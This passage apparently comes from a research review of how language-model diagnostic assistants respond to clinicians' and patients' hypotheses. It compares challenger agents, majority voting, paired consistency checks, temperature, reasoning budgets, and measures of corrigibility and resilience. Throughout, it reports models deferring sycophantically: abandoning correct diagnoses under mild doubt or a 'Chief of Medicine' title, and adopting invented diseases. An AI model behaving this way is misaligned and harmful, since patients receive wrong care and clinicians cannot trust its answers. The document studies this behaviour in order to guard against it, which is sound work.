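*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system of this kind, Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator MAI-DxO, in which a single model plays five doctors. One of them, Dr. Challenger, looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. The other four keep a ranked list of diagnoses, choose tests, control costs and check the output.

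The researchers turned 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into exercises in which the system had to request each finding. OpenAI's o3 solved 78.6% of them alone and 81.9% when it acted as the panel. That difference was not statistically significant, although the panel significantly improved the accuracy of most of the other models.

Nori and colleagues did not test the panel without Dr. Challenger. They read through cases in which the panel and o3 alone disagreed, and credited the panel's readiness to change course to Dr. Challenger and to Dr. Hypothesis, who keeps the list of possible diagnoses. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity. The panel asked about hand sanitiser because Dr. Hypothesis had raised the possibility of a toxin in the first round. The question therefore came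 from listing alternatives, and there is no sign that anyone had to argue against a favoured diagnosis.

Three other studies come closer to measuring what a challenger adds. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) added a "Catfish Agent" to a group of medical agents to disrupt early agreement, and tested the group on hard exam questions. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested a critic based on the one in Ke's study. For each of 2,000 randomly chosen hospital records, the models had to pick out all the patient's diagnoses from a list that also contained wrong ones. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) added a debate between an "Angel" that defends a diagnosis and a "Devil" that attacks it, and tested it on 1,000 patients with heart disease.

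| Study and measure | Model | Without challenger | With challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, correct answers | GPT-4o | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, whole set of diagnoses correct | Llama-3.1-70B | 44.3% | 57.2% |
| Lu and colleagues, whole set of diagnoses correct | Gemma-3-27B | 49.6% | 65.5% |
| Lu and colleagues, whole set of diagnoses correct | GPT-OSS-20B | 60.5% | 47.5% |
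| Lv and colleagues, main diagnosis correct | GPT-4.1-mini | 86.7% | 86.3% |

The result from Wang and colleagues shows most clearly that a challenger can help. Part of the gain depended on tone, since the Catfish Agent scored 45% with a neutral tone and 50% when it objected more forcefully the more readily the others agreed. But the questions came from a set chosen partly because models do badly on it, and objecting will usually help when a group is wrong almost two-thirds of the time.

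The hospital records better show the effect of a critic when the first answer is often right. GPT-OSS-20B had the best score without a critic, but its score fell 13 points when one was added. Its score averaged over individual diagnoses barely changed, from 75.8 to 75.6, which suggests that the critic introduced small errors into lists that had been entirely correct.

Lu and colleagues also tested a neutral judge, a separate call to the model that chose among candidate answers without having to object to any of them. The judge did about as well as the critic with Llama (57.4%) and GPT-OSS (47.9%), but considerably worse with Gemma (56.2%). For Llama and GPT-OSS, the instruction to disagree seems to have added nothing beyond a second review. A simple majority vote, covered in the next section, beat the critic with two of the three models.

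In the study by Lv and colleagues, the debate changed accuracy on the main diagnosis by only four patients in 1,000, although it slightly improved the full list of each patient's conditions. Adding a planner earlier in the same system had a much larger effect, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 86.7%. The planner required the model to predict each test result before seeing it and to make a new plan if the result conflicted with the prediction. It also explored several lines of investigation, so the predictions may account for only part of the gain.

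*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a related technique, in which agents change a finding in the case and measure how much the probability of a diagnosis changes. Removing this step cut accuracy from 43.3% to 23.3%, but the test had only 30 cases, so the difference is six patients. These two results are weak evidence for asking the model for specific predictions instead of general disagreement. In the chest pain case, the clinician could ask what blood pressure to expect in each arm if the patient were having a heart attack, and whether the readings match.

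None of these systems was given a wrong diagnosis by a user. Their agents can also defer to each other. According to *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), a study of debating agents outside medicine, agents that agree too readily end the debate before reaching the right answer and can score below a single agent.

The opposite error, abandoning a correct diagnosis, is just as possible, because an objection can change a model's answer even if it contains no evidence. In the experiments by Manoranjan and colleagues, a patient who only expressed mild doubt changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who argued for a particular disease. A challenger that objects every time could therefore cause this error. *Dialectic-Med* (2026) includes a possible safeguard, a mediator that checks whether the opponent's counter-evidence is sound and ends the debate when there is no new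 evidence.

### The cost of longer lists

Each additional diagnosis may be a reason to order another test. In the Microsoft study, GPT-4o solved 49.3% of the cases at an average cost of $2,745 per patient for tests and visits, while o3 solved 78.6% at $7,850. Nori and colleagues suggest that stronger models consider more diagnoses and order more tests to confirm or exclude them, while weaker models save money by never ordering the test that would give the answer. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the extra cost comes from considering more diagnoses.

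Considering alternatives doesn't have to increase costs if something else limits testing. The o3 panel, which included Dr. Challenger, spent $4,735 per patient, about 40% less than o3 alone. Its instructions limited it to three leading diagnoses and three tests per round, and Dr. Stewardship could veto expensive tests that were unlikely to help. One version with a budget correctly diagnosed 79.9% of cases for about $2,400 per patient.

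These savings may not carry over to an ordinary emergency department. The study included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so it could not measure false alarms. Suppose a model's list prompts five tests in a patient with nothing seriously wrong, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

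Requiring a set number of alternatives also encourages padding. Even without such a requirement, GPT-5-mini listed roughly 1.6 diagnoses per question that were not on the plausible list when it answered the original patient messages in the study by Li and colleagues. Extra entries take time to read and make a dangerous diagnosis easier to miss. None of the studies of prompts and challengers measured reading time.

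For this reason, it seems better to ask for a short ranked list and a separate list of dangerous conditions that nobody has excluded. How likely a disease is and how urgently a doctor should exclude it are different questions. Let p be the probability that the man with chest pain has a dissection, H the harm of giving him heparin if he does, and D the harm of delaying heparin for a scan if he doesn't. Ignoring the cost and risks of the scan, the doctor should scan first if

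pH > (1 − p)D.

If H is 20 times D, an illustrative figure, the scan is worth doing first whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. At that probability, dissection could rank fourth on an accurate differential and still be a reason to delay the heparin. If the clinician was right about the heart attack, scanning first causes the delay D, and a model that finds some dangerous condition to exclude in every patient will cause that delay every time.

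## Repeated sampling, consistency checks and longer reasoning

A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a clinician who asks once doesn't know how typical the answer is. Asking repeatedly and comparing the answers is often called a consistency check, but the term covers two procedures that catch different errors.

The first is majority voting, which researchers also call self-consistency:

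1. Send the same message 20 times, each time in a new session.
2. List the diagnoses and next steps in each answer, counting different names for the same thing as one item.
3. Keep the items that appear in more than half of the answers.

The second is a paired check:

1. Send the findings alone 20 times, each time in a new session.
2. Send the same findings with the clinician's hypothesis 20 times.
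3. Compare how often each diagnosis comes first and how often each next step appears.
4. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, flag the case and show the clinician both.

A majority vote over 20 runs can't reveal the influence of a hypothesis in the message, because all 20 runs include it. A paired check can reveal it, but can't show which set of answers is right.

### What a majority vote removes

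Suppose that an item has a probability p of appearing in any one answer. The chance that it appears in at least 11 of 20 answers, and so survives the vote, is

Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 11 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 20. The table also shows a vote over five answers, because *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, suggests submitting a prompt three to five times.

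| Chance of appearing in one answer | Survives a vote over 5 answers | Survives a vote over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Less than 0.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 99.7% |

Voting therefore removes occasional errors and keeps frequent ones. Suppose the model recommends heparin for the man with chest pain in 30% of its answers when it sees only the findings. A vote over 20 of these blind answers would almost always remove the recommendation. If seeing the clinician's plan raises that share to 80%, the vote would almost always keep the recommendation. The clinician may then trust it more, because about 16 of the 20 answers agree.

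The case for majority voting comes from an eighteenth-century theorem by Condorcet. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Repeated runs of one model don't meet the second condition, because the same model with the same prompt tends to make the same mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N runs are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

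N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.3 between errors, eight runs are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes and 20 runs to 3.0. The limit is about 3.3, however many runs are added. In the study, giving each run a different problem-solving strategy to make the errors less alike didn't help.

Voting can even lower accuracy. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, each additional run makes that answer more likely to win the vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small models with votes over 64 answers and found that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science questions. Two low-compute tests meant to identify the questions where voting would help did not prevent this.

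### Filtering out harmful next steps

Lopez and colleagues applied a majority filter to the harmful next steps in their misleading input. They counted how many of these steps each model repeated in at least one of its 20 runs, and how many in more than half. The table shows averages over all 21 configurations.

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one run | Left after the filter | Relative reduction |
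|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 76.3% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 83.5% |

The filter removed every potentially fatal step in ten of the 21 configurations, but GPT-4o kept 29.6% of these steps and LLaMA-3.3-70B kept 33.3%. These two models account for more than half of the 5.3% average, and the other 19 configurations kept about 2.5% on average. The filter worked worst in the models that copied most, as expected from the arithmetic.

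The reductions are larger than a clinician would notice, because the first column counts any step that appeared at least once in 20 runs. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20. A clinician who asked once would probably not see that step, but its removal still counts toward the filter's reduction.

The filter also removes good advice. Lopez and colleagues applied the same rule to 214 helpful steps from the expert input. On average, the filter kept 73.1% of them and removed 20.5%, and the models never repeated the other 6.4%. The filter kept 95.8% with GPT-4o, but 51.4% to 55.1% with the Gemini models. A model that copies little from the clinician repeats fewer of the clinician's ideas, good and bad, so many of the good ones fail to reach a majority.

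A hospital would also find the filter harder to run than the researchers did. They already had a list of the clinician's steps and used another model, GPT-5.1, to check whether each answer recommended them. A working filter would have to extract every recommendation from 20 answers and decide which ones were the same. It would also have to deal with harmful steps that were not on the clinician's list, which this test did not count.

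### Voting on diagnoses

Lopez and colleagues tested the filter only on next steps. A majority rule seems a poor way to filter diagnoses. If the model lists aortic dissection in 30% of its answers, the vote will nearly always delete it, although that frequency is ample reason to consider a disease that could kill the patient.

The benefit of repeated sampling also depends heavily on whether the runs are blind. In the sixth case from the clinical trial, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 90% of its blind runs but in only 4 of 180 runs after seeing doctors' wrong answers. There were 20 runs for each doctor, so a majority vote would have removed the diagnosis every time. A majority vote over 20 blind runs would have kept it nearly 100% of the time.

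It therefore makes sense to withhold the hypothesis first and then repeat the question. A hospital could also require a majority of the answers to agree before the software recommends a risky treatment, but show any dangerous diagnosis that appears in two or three answers. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it would bring back some of the padding that comes with longer lists.

### Why a lower temperature does not help

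Developers can make a model's answers more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At temperature T, the model raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of zero, it always chooses the most likely word.

A lower temperature strengthens whichever answer is ahead, much as voting does. Suppose the model is about to name the leading diagnosis and, at a temperature of 1, gives dissection a 60% chance and heart attack 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, dissection's chance rises to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%. If the clinician's remark has already reversed the two probabilities, the same change raises heart attack's chance to 69%.

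Zuo and colleagues tested four temperatures between 0 and 1 with their simulated patients. When the patient favoured no diagnosis, lowering the temperature raised accuracy by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the patient was convinced of a diagnosis, lowering it did not consistently help the stronger models and made the weaker ones less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost another 13.3 points, which left it below the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3.5-Turbo lost another 2.8 points.

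The researchers suggest that a model at low temperature commits early to the patient's explanation and is less likely to reconsider as the conversation continues. The stronger models became more accurate with neutral patients but not with convinced ones, so the accuracy gap between the two groups widened, even though average accuracy may have improved.

Users can't set the temperature of some models. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, the providers fixed it at 1 for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models whenever those models reasoned at length.

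### Comparing answers with and without the hypothesis

Researchers use paired prompts to measure deference across many cases. Lopez and colleagues used them when they found that models had copied the clinician's list. Paired prompts are harder to use for warning a clinician about one patient, because an answer can change for reasons other than deference.

Manoranjan and colleagues separated changes toward the user's belief from other changes. Nine models gave a differential for each of 1,391 cases, and then a simulated patient argued for a wrong diagnosis without adding any clinical information. The leading diagnosis changed in 42.7% of conversations, to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% and to something else in 19.5%. Treating every change as adoption of the patient's belief would therefore have been wrong for nearly half of the changes. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two most resistant models,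 changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations when the patient's belief was close to the truth, but adopted that belief in only 15.7%. A paired check should therefore report the new diagnosis as well as the fact that it changed.

Ordinary variation between runs also causes false alarms. If the model ranks dissection first in 70% of blind answers and heart attack first in the other 30%, two runs of the same blind message will produce different leading diagnoses 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing one blind answer with one exposed answer would therefore be almost useless for this patient. With 20 answers of each kind, a fall from 14 dissections to 6 would be hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test), but a fall from 4 to 1 with five of each kind could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

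Even repeated runs don't prove that the hypothesis caused the change in a model's answer, because any change of wording can affect the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam cases. Changing the patient's sex altered 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and rewording a single sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of bias.

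They then re-examined a study of triage questions, using two Llama models and edits that changed the patient's sex or the tone of the message. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had a larger effect than the variation between repeated runs. Only two of those 14 still stood out when compared with harmless rewording. Rewording more of the text also had a larger effect. As the share of altered text rose from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that changed on one question rose from 6% to 14%.

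A paired check therefore needs a third set of runs with a harmless addition about as long as the clinician's remark. Yang and colleagues used "A family member came with me to the appointment" as one control. If the heart attack remark changes the answers no more than a sentence like that does, the flag is a false alarm.

*SWAY* (2026), a study outside medicine, instead compares a prompt that nudges the model toward a view with a matching prompt that nudges it away. In the chest pain case, the clinician's software could compare "I think this is a heart attack" with "I doubt this is a heart attack." The messages are about equally long and name the same disease, so a difference between the answers probably comes from the opinion. But this comparison would miss any effect of merely mentioning the disease, and a mention can matter even when the doctor is dismissing that diagnosis.

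To remove unstable answers before testing for deference, Chen and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the order of the options. They then added wrong opinions. A hospital can use the same stability test, but it can't check an answer about a real patient against a known diagnosis. The results show that pressure alone can change a stable answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, stating a wrong opinion changed the answer to 32.8% of the retained questions, and an objection that named no alternative changed 38.6%. In Gemma-2-9B, such an objection changed only 0.8%.

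### What a flag can and cannot tell the clinician

A flag shows that the hypothesis affected the answer, but the new answer may be better or worse. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that one kind of altered prompt changed about 19.5% of answers in both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano. Accuracy fell by only 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano, because some changes replaced one wrong answer with another.

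Many of the changes a clinician's hypothesis makes to the model's answer will be improvements if the case is hard and the clinician is usually right. Suppose three-quarters of clinicians' lists contain the correct diagnosis. At the rates for GPT-5 without extended reasoning (+20.3 and −10.4 points), seeing the clinician's list would add the correct diagnosis to the model's list about 15 times in every 100 consultations and remove it about 3 times (net changes). Treating every flagged change as a mistake would then be wrong most of the time, though many of the improvements would only repeat what the clinician had written.

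The trial submissions give the opposite result, because GPT-4o had been right in nearly every blind run. It gained the correct diagnosis in a net 8 runs and lost it in a net 176 after seeing the doctors' answers. To interpret a flag, a hospital would need to know how its model and clinicians compare on that kind of case.

If a consistency check raises no flag, the diagnosis may still be wrong. The model may have been wrong in both sets of answers, or the findings may already have favoured the clinician's theory when they were entered. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026), which presented each of 300 cases in several matching versions, also distinguishes stable answers from correct ones and recommends reporting both stability and correctness.

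For a single patient, the most useful part of a paired check may be the blind half, since it is an ordinary blind consultation. The flag is better suited to auditing a model before a hospital adopts it. Such an audit needs many different cases, because a hospital that tried only a dozen could easily miss the ones that lead the model to defer. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested five models on 500 medical questions to which a user had attached a false claim. The odds of deference were about 67 times as high for an especially prone question as for an average one, but only 3.2 times as high for an especially prone model as for an average one.

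### Longer reasoning before the answer

Lopez and colleagues also compared settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Some settings are limits in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The table shows how many points of inclusion each model lost to misleading input. Some figures are calculated from results that the researchers report separately for older and newer cases.

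| Model | Points lost, from least to most reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4 (none), 5.5 (minimal), 4.4 (low), 2.8 (medium), 1.7 (high) |
| Qwen3-80B | 11.7 (none), 3.9 (reasoning version) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 (none), 4.9 (1,024 tokens), 1.6 (16k), 2.9 (32k) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.1 (none), 5.2 (1,024 tokens), 1.1 (16k), 0.8 (32k) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.9 (low), 0.1 (high) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7 (low), −0.2 (high) |

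GPT-5's inclusion under misleading input rose steadily with more reasoning, from 65.1% without reasoning to 80.8% at the high setting. About 7 points of this 15.7-point gain came from better diagnosis in general, since accuracy with the vignette alone also rose. The other 8.7 came from a narrower gap between the two conditions. The recovered share is 151%, and the remaining gap is 1.7 points. The extra reasoning did not lower inclusion with expert input.

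The largest drops in the table may not come from reasoning alone. The GPT-5 that didn't reason was a separate version that OpenAI offered for chat, and the two Qwen3 versions also differed in training. Within the version of GPT-5 that could reason, the loss fell from 5.5 to 1.7 points, which is a fairer estimate of the reasoning setting's effect and still a useful improvement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern. Both Claude models lost the most with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, more than with no extended reasoning. Lopez and colleagues suggest that a little reasoning may not protect a model. A short budget might let it elaborate on the clinician's theory but not test it, though the experiment can't confirm this.

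Training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will resist false claims. In tests by Ping and colleagues, when the initial question included a false claim, Qwen3-235B-Thinking accepted it in 0.15% of trials and GPT-OSS-120B in 0.81%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, also a reasoning model, accepted it in 4.50%, the highest rate of the five models. Mistral-Small-24B, which is not a reasoning model, accepted it in 4.37%.

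Agreement among 20 runs is weaker evidence of correctness when a model uses reasoning, because its wrong answers also match more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with free-form answers, reasoning reduced the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Weighting answers by the model's apparent confidence did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 tests.

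More reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to correct when it was wrong, which matters once the clinician begins to argue with it.

### Calls, delay and money

A vote in the style of Lopez and colleagues takes 20 calls per case, a paired check takes 40, and a paired check with a control for wording takes 60. Comparing the answers takes more calls unless a person does it.

The researchers used GPT-5's January 2026 prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to an assumed case with 3,000 input tokens and a visible answer of 1,500 tokens. The last column adds 8,000 reasoning tokens, which are billed as output.

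| Procedure | Calls | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| Majority vote | 20 | $0.38 | $1.98 |
| Paired check | 40 | $0.75 | $3.95 |
| Paired check with control | 60 | $1.13 | $5.93 |

These sums are small compared with the price of a scan, though they would add up for a hospital with thousands of consultations a day. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the same checks would cost roughly two and a half to three times as much.

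The delay depends on how the software sends the calls. If it sends all 20 or 60 at once, the clinician waits for the slowest answer and then for the comparison. Longer reasoning delays every answer, because the model has to finish reasoning before it writes the conclusion. Lopez and colleagues estimated costs but did not report response times, so we can't tell from their results whether the checks are fast enough for an emergency department.

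Paying for a more expensive model is not a reliable substitute, because price predicted resistance to misleading input poorly in the tests. GPT-4o lost the most accuracy despite its mid-range price, while all four Gemini configurations lost less than 3 points, including those of Gemini 3 Flash, priced at $0.50 and $3 per million tokens. A hospital using a model as susceptible to misleading input as GPT-4o would probably gain more from replacing it than from querying it 20 times.

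## Revealing the hypothesis after the model has answered

After a blind consultation, someone has to combine the model's differential with the clinician's own view. The easiest way is to continue the conversation, but this reveals the hypothesis to the model and may change its answer. Suppose the model has ranked aortic dissection first for the man with chest pain, and the clinician replies, "I suspect a heart attack and plan to start heparin." The model might then attribute the raised troponin to a heart attack and move dissection to third place, even though the reply contains no new findings about the patient.

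Conversely, if the model had ranked a heart attack first and the clinician suspected dissection, the model might defend its list and talk the clinician out of the scan.

### Whether a first answer holds

Manoranjan and colleagues used this order in the experiments described earlier. Each of the nine models listed five diagnoses, and the simulated patient then sent three messages insisting on a particular diagnosis. The researchers varied how far this belief was from the truth, using the correct diagnosis, a plausible wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome".

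The models adopted wrong beliefs in 23.2% of conversations and changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7%. They adopted plausible wrong diagnoses more often, at an average rate of 32.1%, although the rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were much lower. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, put even the invented disease first in half of its conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

The study also included a patient who only asked practical questions and one who expressed mild doubt without naming another disease. The table shows how often six of the models had changed their leading diagnosis by the end.

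| Model | Practical questions | Mild doubt | Plausible wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.2% | 63.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.5% | 42.9% | 33.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.7% | 40.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.5% | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.2% | 91.5% | 79.2% |

The first column shows how much the answers drift when nobody objects. For most models the drift is small, so the objections caused most of the changes in the other two columns.

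Many of the abandoned diagnoses were correct. When the patient argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis in the cases adapted from exam questions, Claude Sonnet 5 kept 79.4% of its correct diagnoses and Gemma-3-27B kept 17.7%. A model's stated confidence poorly predicted which diagnoses it would keep. The models rated their confidence in nearly all their leading diagnoses 4 or 5 out of 5, but when the patient expressed mild doubt, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 42.0% of the diagnoses it had rated 5.

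Answering first therefore doesn't stop the model from changing its answer. It may still help a little, but the study can't show this because it never had the patient state the belief first.

These patients were more insistent than most clinicians would be, and the models' reasoning was switched off. The most persuasive type of patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. The models adopted this patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three types. But in every model except Gemma-3-27B, at least 70% of the changes came right after the patient's first message, before the patient had repeated the belief, so a clinician who mentions the hypothesis only once could still change the answer.

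Ending the conversation after the first answer would prevent these losses but also prevent corrections. When the patient named the correct diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to it from a wrong one in 6.7% of conversations and Llama-3.1-8B in 51.9%. Eight of the nine models adopted the patient's belief more often when it was correct than when it was wrong, although for Gemma-3-27B the difference between correct and plausible wrong beliefs was only 1.4 points.

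Models also dropped correct diagnoses that the patient was arguing for, and no model kept more than 77% of them. Manoranjan and colleagues suggest that some patients sounded as if they were objecting, because they had been instructed to argue against the model whatever it had said. A clinician who agrees with the blind list should probably say so plainly before asking anything else.

### How the source of an opinion affects the revision

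A clinician may push less than these patients did, but a clinician's opinion carries more weight. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, measured this by attributing the same wrong diagnosis to different people. They gave seven models the findings of 1,035 cases over several messages and asked for a diagnosis. Then they told the model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured the wrong disease, and asked it to reconsider. The model could decline to answer. The models had all the findings before they received the opinion, so the study measures how they respond to an opinion without new evidence.

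Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. The table shows the share of all cases in which a correct diagnosis became wrong, and in how many of those that became wrong after the clinicians' opinion the model switched to the suggested disease.

| Model | Changed to wrong after clinicians' opinion | Changed to wrong after neighbours' opinion | Clinician-induced errors that matched the suggestion |
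|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 1.4% | 87.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.7% | 2.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 1.8% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 1.2% | 97.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 19.5% | 4.3% | 90.6% |
| Med42-70B | 33.1% | 2.3% | 95.6% |
| Med42-8B | 37.3% | 5.6% | 96.4% |

The four models at the bottom, which lost the most correct diagnoses, are built for medicine. Perhaps medical training makes a model defer to clinicians' opinions as well as teaching it clinical facts, but the study did not compare the same model before and after such training.

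The two messages differed in wording as well as source. In a control with GPT-5-mini, Fang and colleagues changed only who was said to hold the opinion. Accuracy was 64.9% when the opinion was attributed to clinicians and 71.8% when it was attributed to neighbours. This 6.9-point difference is about half the gap in the main comparison for that model, so the rest probably came from the other wording differences.

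A model may be more likely to abandon a correct answer when the clinician who disagrees is senior. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) pressed GPT-4o for three rounds on medical questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o abandoned 16.2% of its answers when the user only asked it to check them, 58.1% when the user presented a wrong answer as the safer choice, and 96.2% when the user was a "Chief of Medicine" who disagreed. GPT-4o is old and unusually compliant, so newer models may do much better.

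When revealing the hypothesis, a clinician can at least leave out their title and write "Another possibility is a heart attack." This may not help much if the assistant's standing instructions already describe its users as doctors.

### Corrigibility and resilience

Lopez and colleagues used the 61 journal cases to test how models respond when a clinician argues with them. They asked each model to choose a single diagnosis from its own differential. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In the main comparison, each argument gave five supporting reasons consistent with the case.

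Corrigibility is how often a model switched to the correct diagnosis after initially giving a wrong one. Resilience is how often a model kept an initially correct diagnosis when the clinician argued for a wrong but plausible one.

| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 93.5% | 25.4% | 18.9 |
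| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 93.4% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 20.1 |

Neither figure alone shows good judgment. A program that always agreed with the clinician would score 100% for corrigibility and 0% for resilience, and one that never changed its answer would score 0% and 100%. A program that tossed a coin would score 50% on both. The two scores add up to 100% in all three cases, so the last column roughly shows how much a model responds to whether the argument is right. GPT-4o switched almost every time in both directions, so its medical reasoning can't be judged from its perfect corrigibility.

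More reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and the last column fell by half. Part of that fall may have a harmless explanation, since a model that reasons more gets the easier cases right on the first answer, and the errors left to correct may be in the difficult cases.

Which version of GPT-5 is preferable in an argument depends on who tends to be right. Consider only disagreements in which either the clinician or the model is correct, and let w be the share in which it is the clinician. With corrigibility C and resilience R, the model ends up with the correct diagnosis in a share

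wC + (1 − w)R

of these disagreements. By the figures in the table, GPT-5 without reasoning does better when w is above about 40%, and GPT-5 with more reasoning does better below that. But reasoning also makes the first answer more accurate, so the model would be the one in the wrong less often. A clinician who is wrong also needs the model's help more than one who is right, which is a reason to value resilience more highly than this formula does.

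Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, but in only 16.5% when the clinician just named it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning gave it up in 42.9% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and 73.9% when the clinician didn't. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the Claude model may examine an explicit argument more critically and treat a bare statement as an authoritative judgment. So hospitals can't give clinicians a single rule for phrasing challenges that will suit every model.

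The plausibility of the wrong diagnosis mattered more consistently. In 20 of the 21 configurations, models accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than one that the case contradicted or that no expert would have considered. Even so, GPT-4o accepted the contradicted diagnoses 88.8% of the time.

These results may not apply to blind consultation, because the model had seen the expert's list before it produced the differential that it later defended or abandoned. The researchers also used only conversations in which that differential contained the correct diagnosis. A model might hold more firmly to a diagnosis it had reached alone, but nobody has measured this with the same arguments.

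Counting switches also does not measure how well the model explains itself. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores resistance to a misleading user from 1 to 5. A model that keeps its position without explaining why the user is wrong scores 3. To score 5, it must explain the clinical basis for disagreeing, and must neither give in nor become unhelpfully rigid. The clinician in the chest pain case needs that explanation, because "I still think it is a dissection" gives them much less to check than the difference in blood pressure between the arms.

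### Ways of combining the two lists

A hospital can limit the damage from a bad revision by changing how the two lists come together. The table gives four options. (In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model itself wrote a combined list, which the next section covers.)

| Option | In the chest pain case | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the blind list unaltered beside any revision | The screen shows that dissection was first before the clinician mentioned a heart attack | Untested |
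| Require a cited finding for each change | The model must say which finding moved dissection to third place | Untested, though a related prompt helped |
| Let a fresh session compare the lists | A new session receives the findings and two unlabelled lists | Untested on differentials, with weak results outside medicine |
| Leave the comparison to people | The clinician, or a second doctor, decides between the lists | Tested on simpler choices than a differential |

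#### Keeping the blind list

Software can save the first answer, display it beside the revised one, and mark any differences. This requires almost no extra resources and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Nobody has tested whether clinicians look at the saved answer or act on it.

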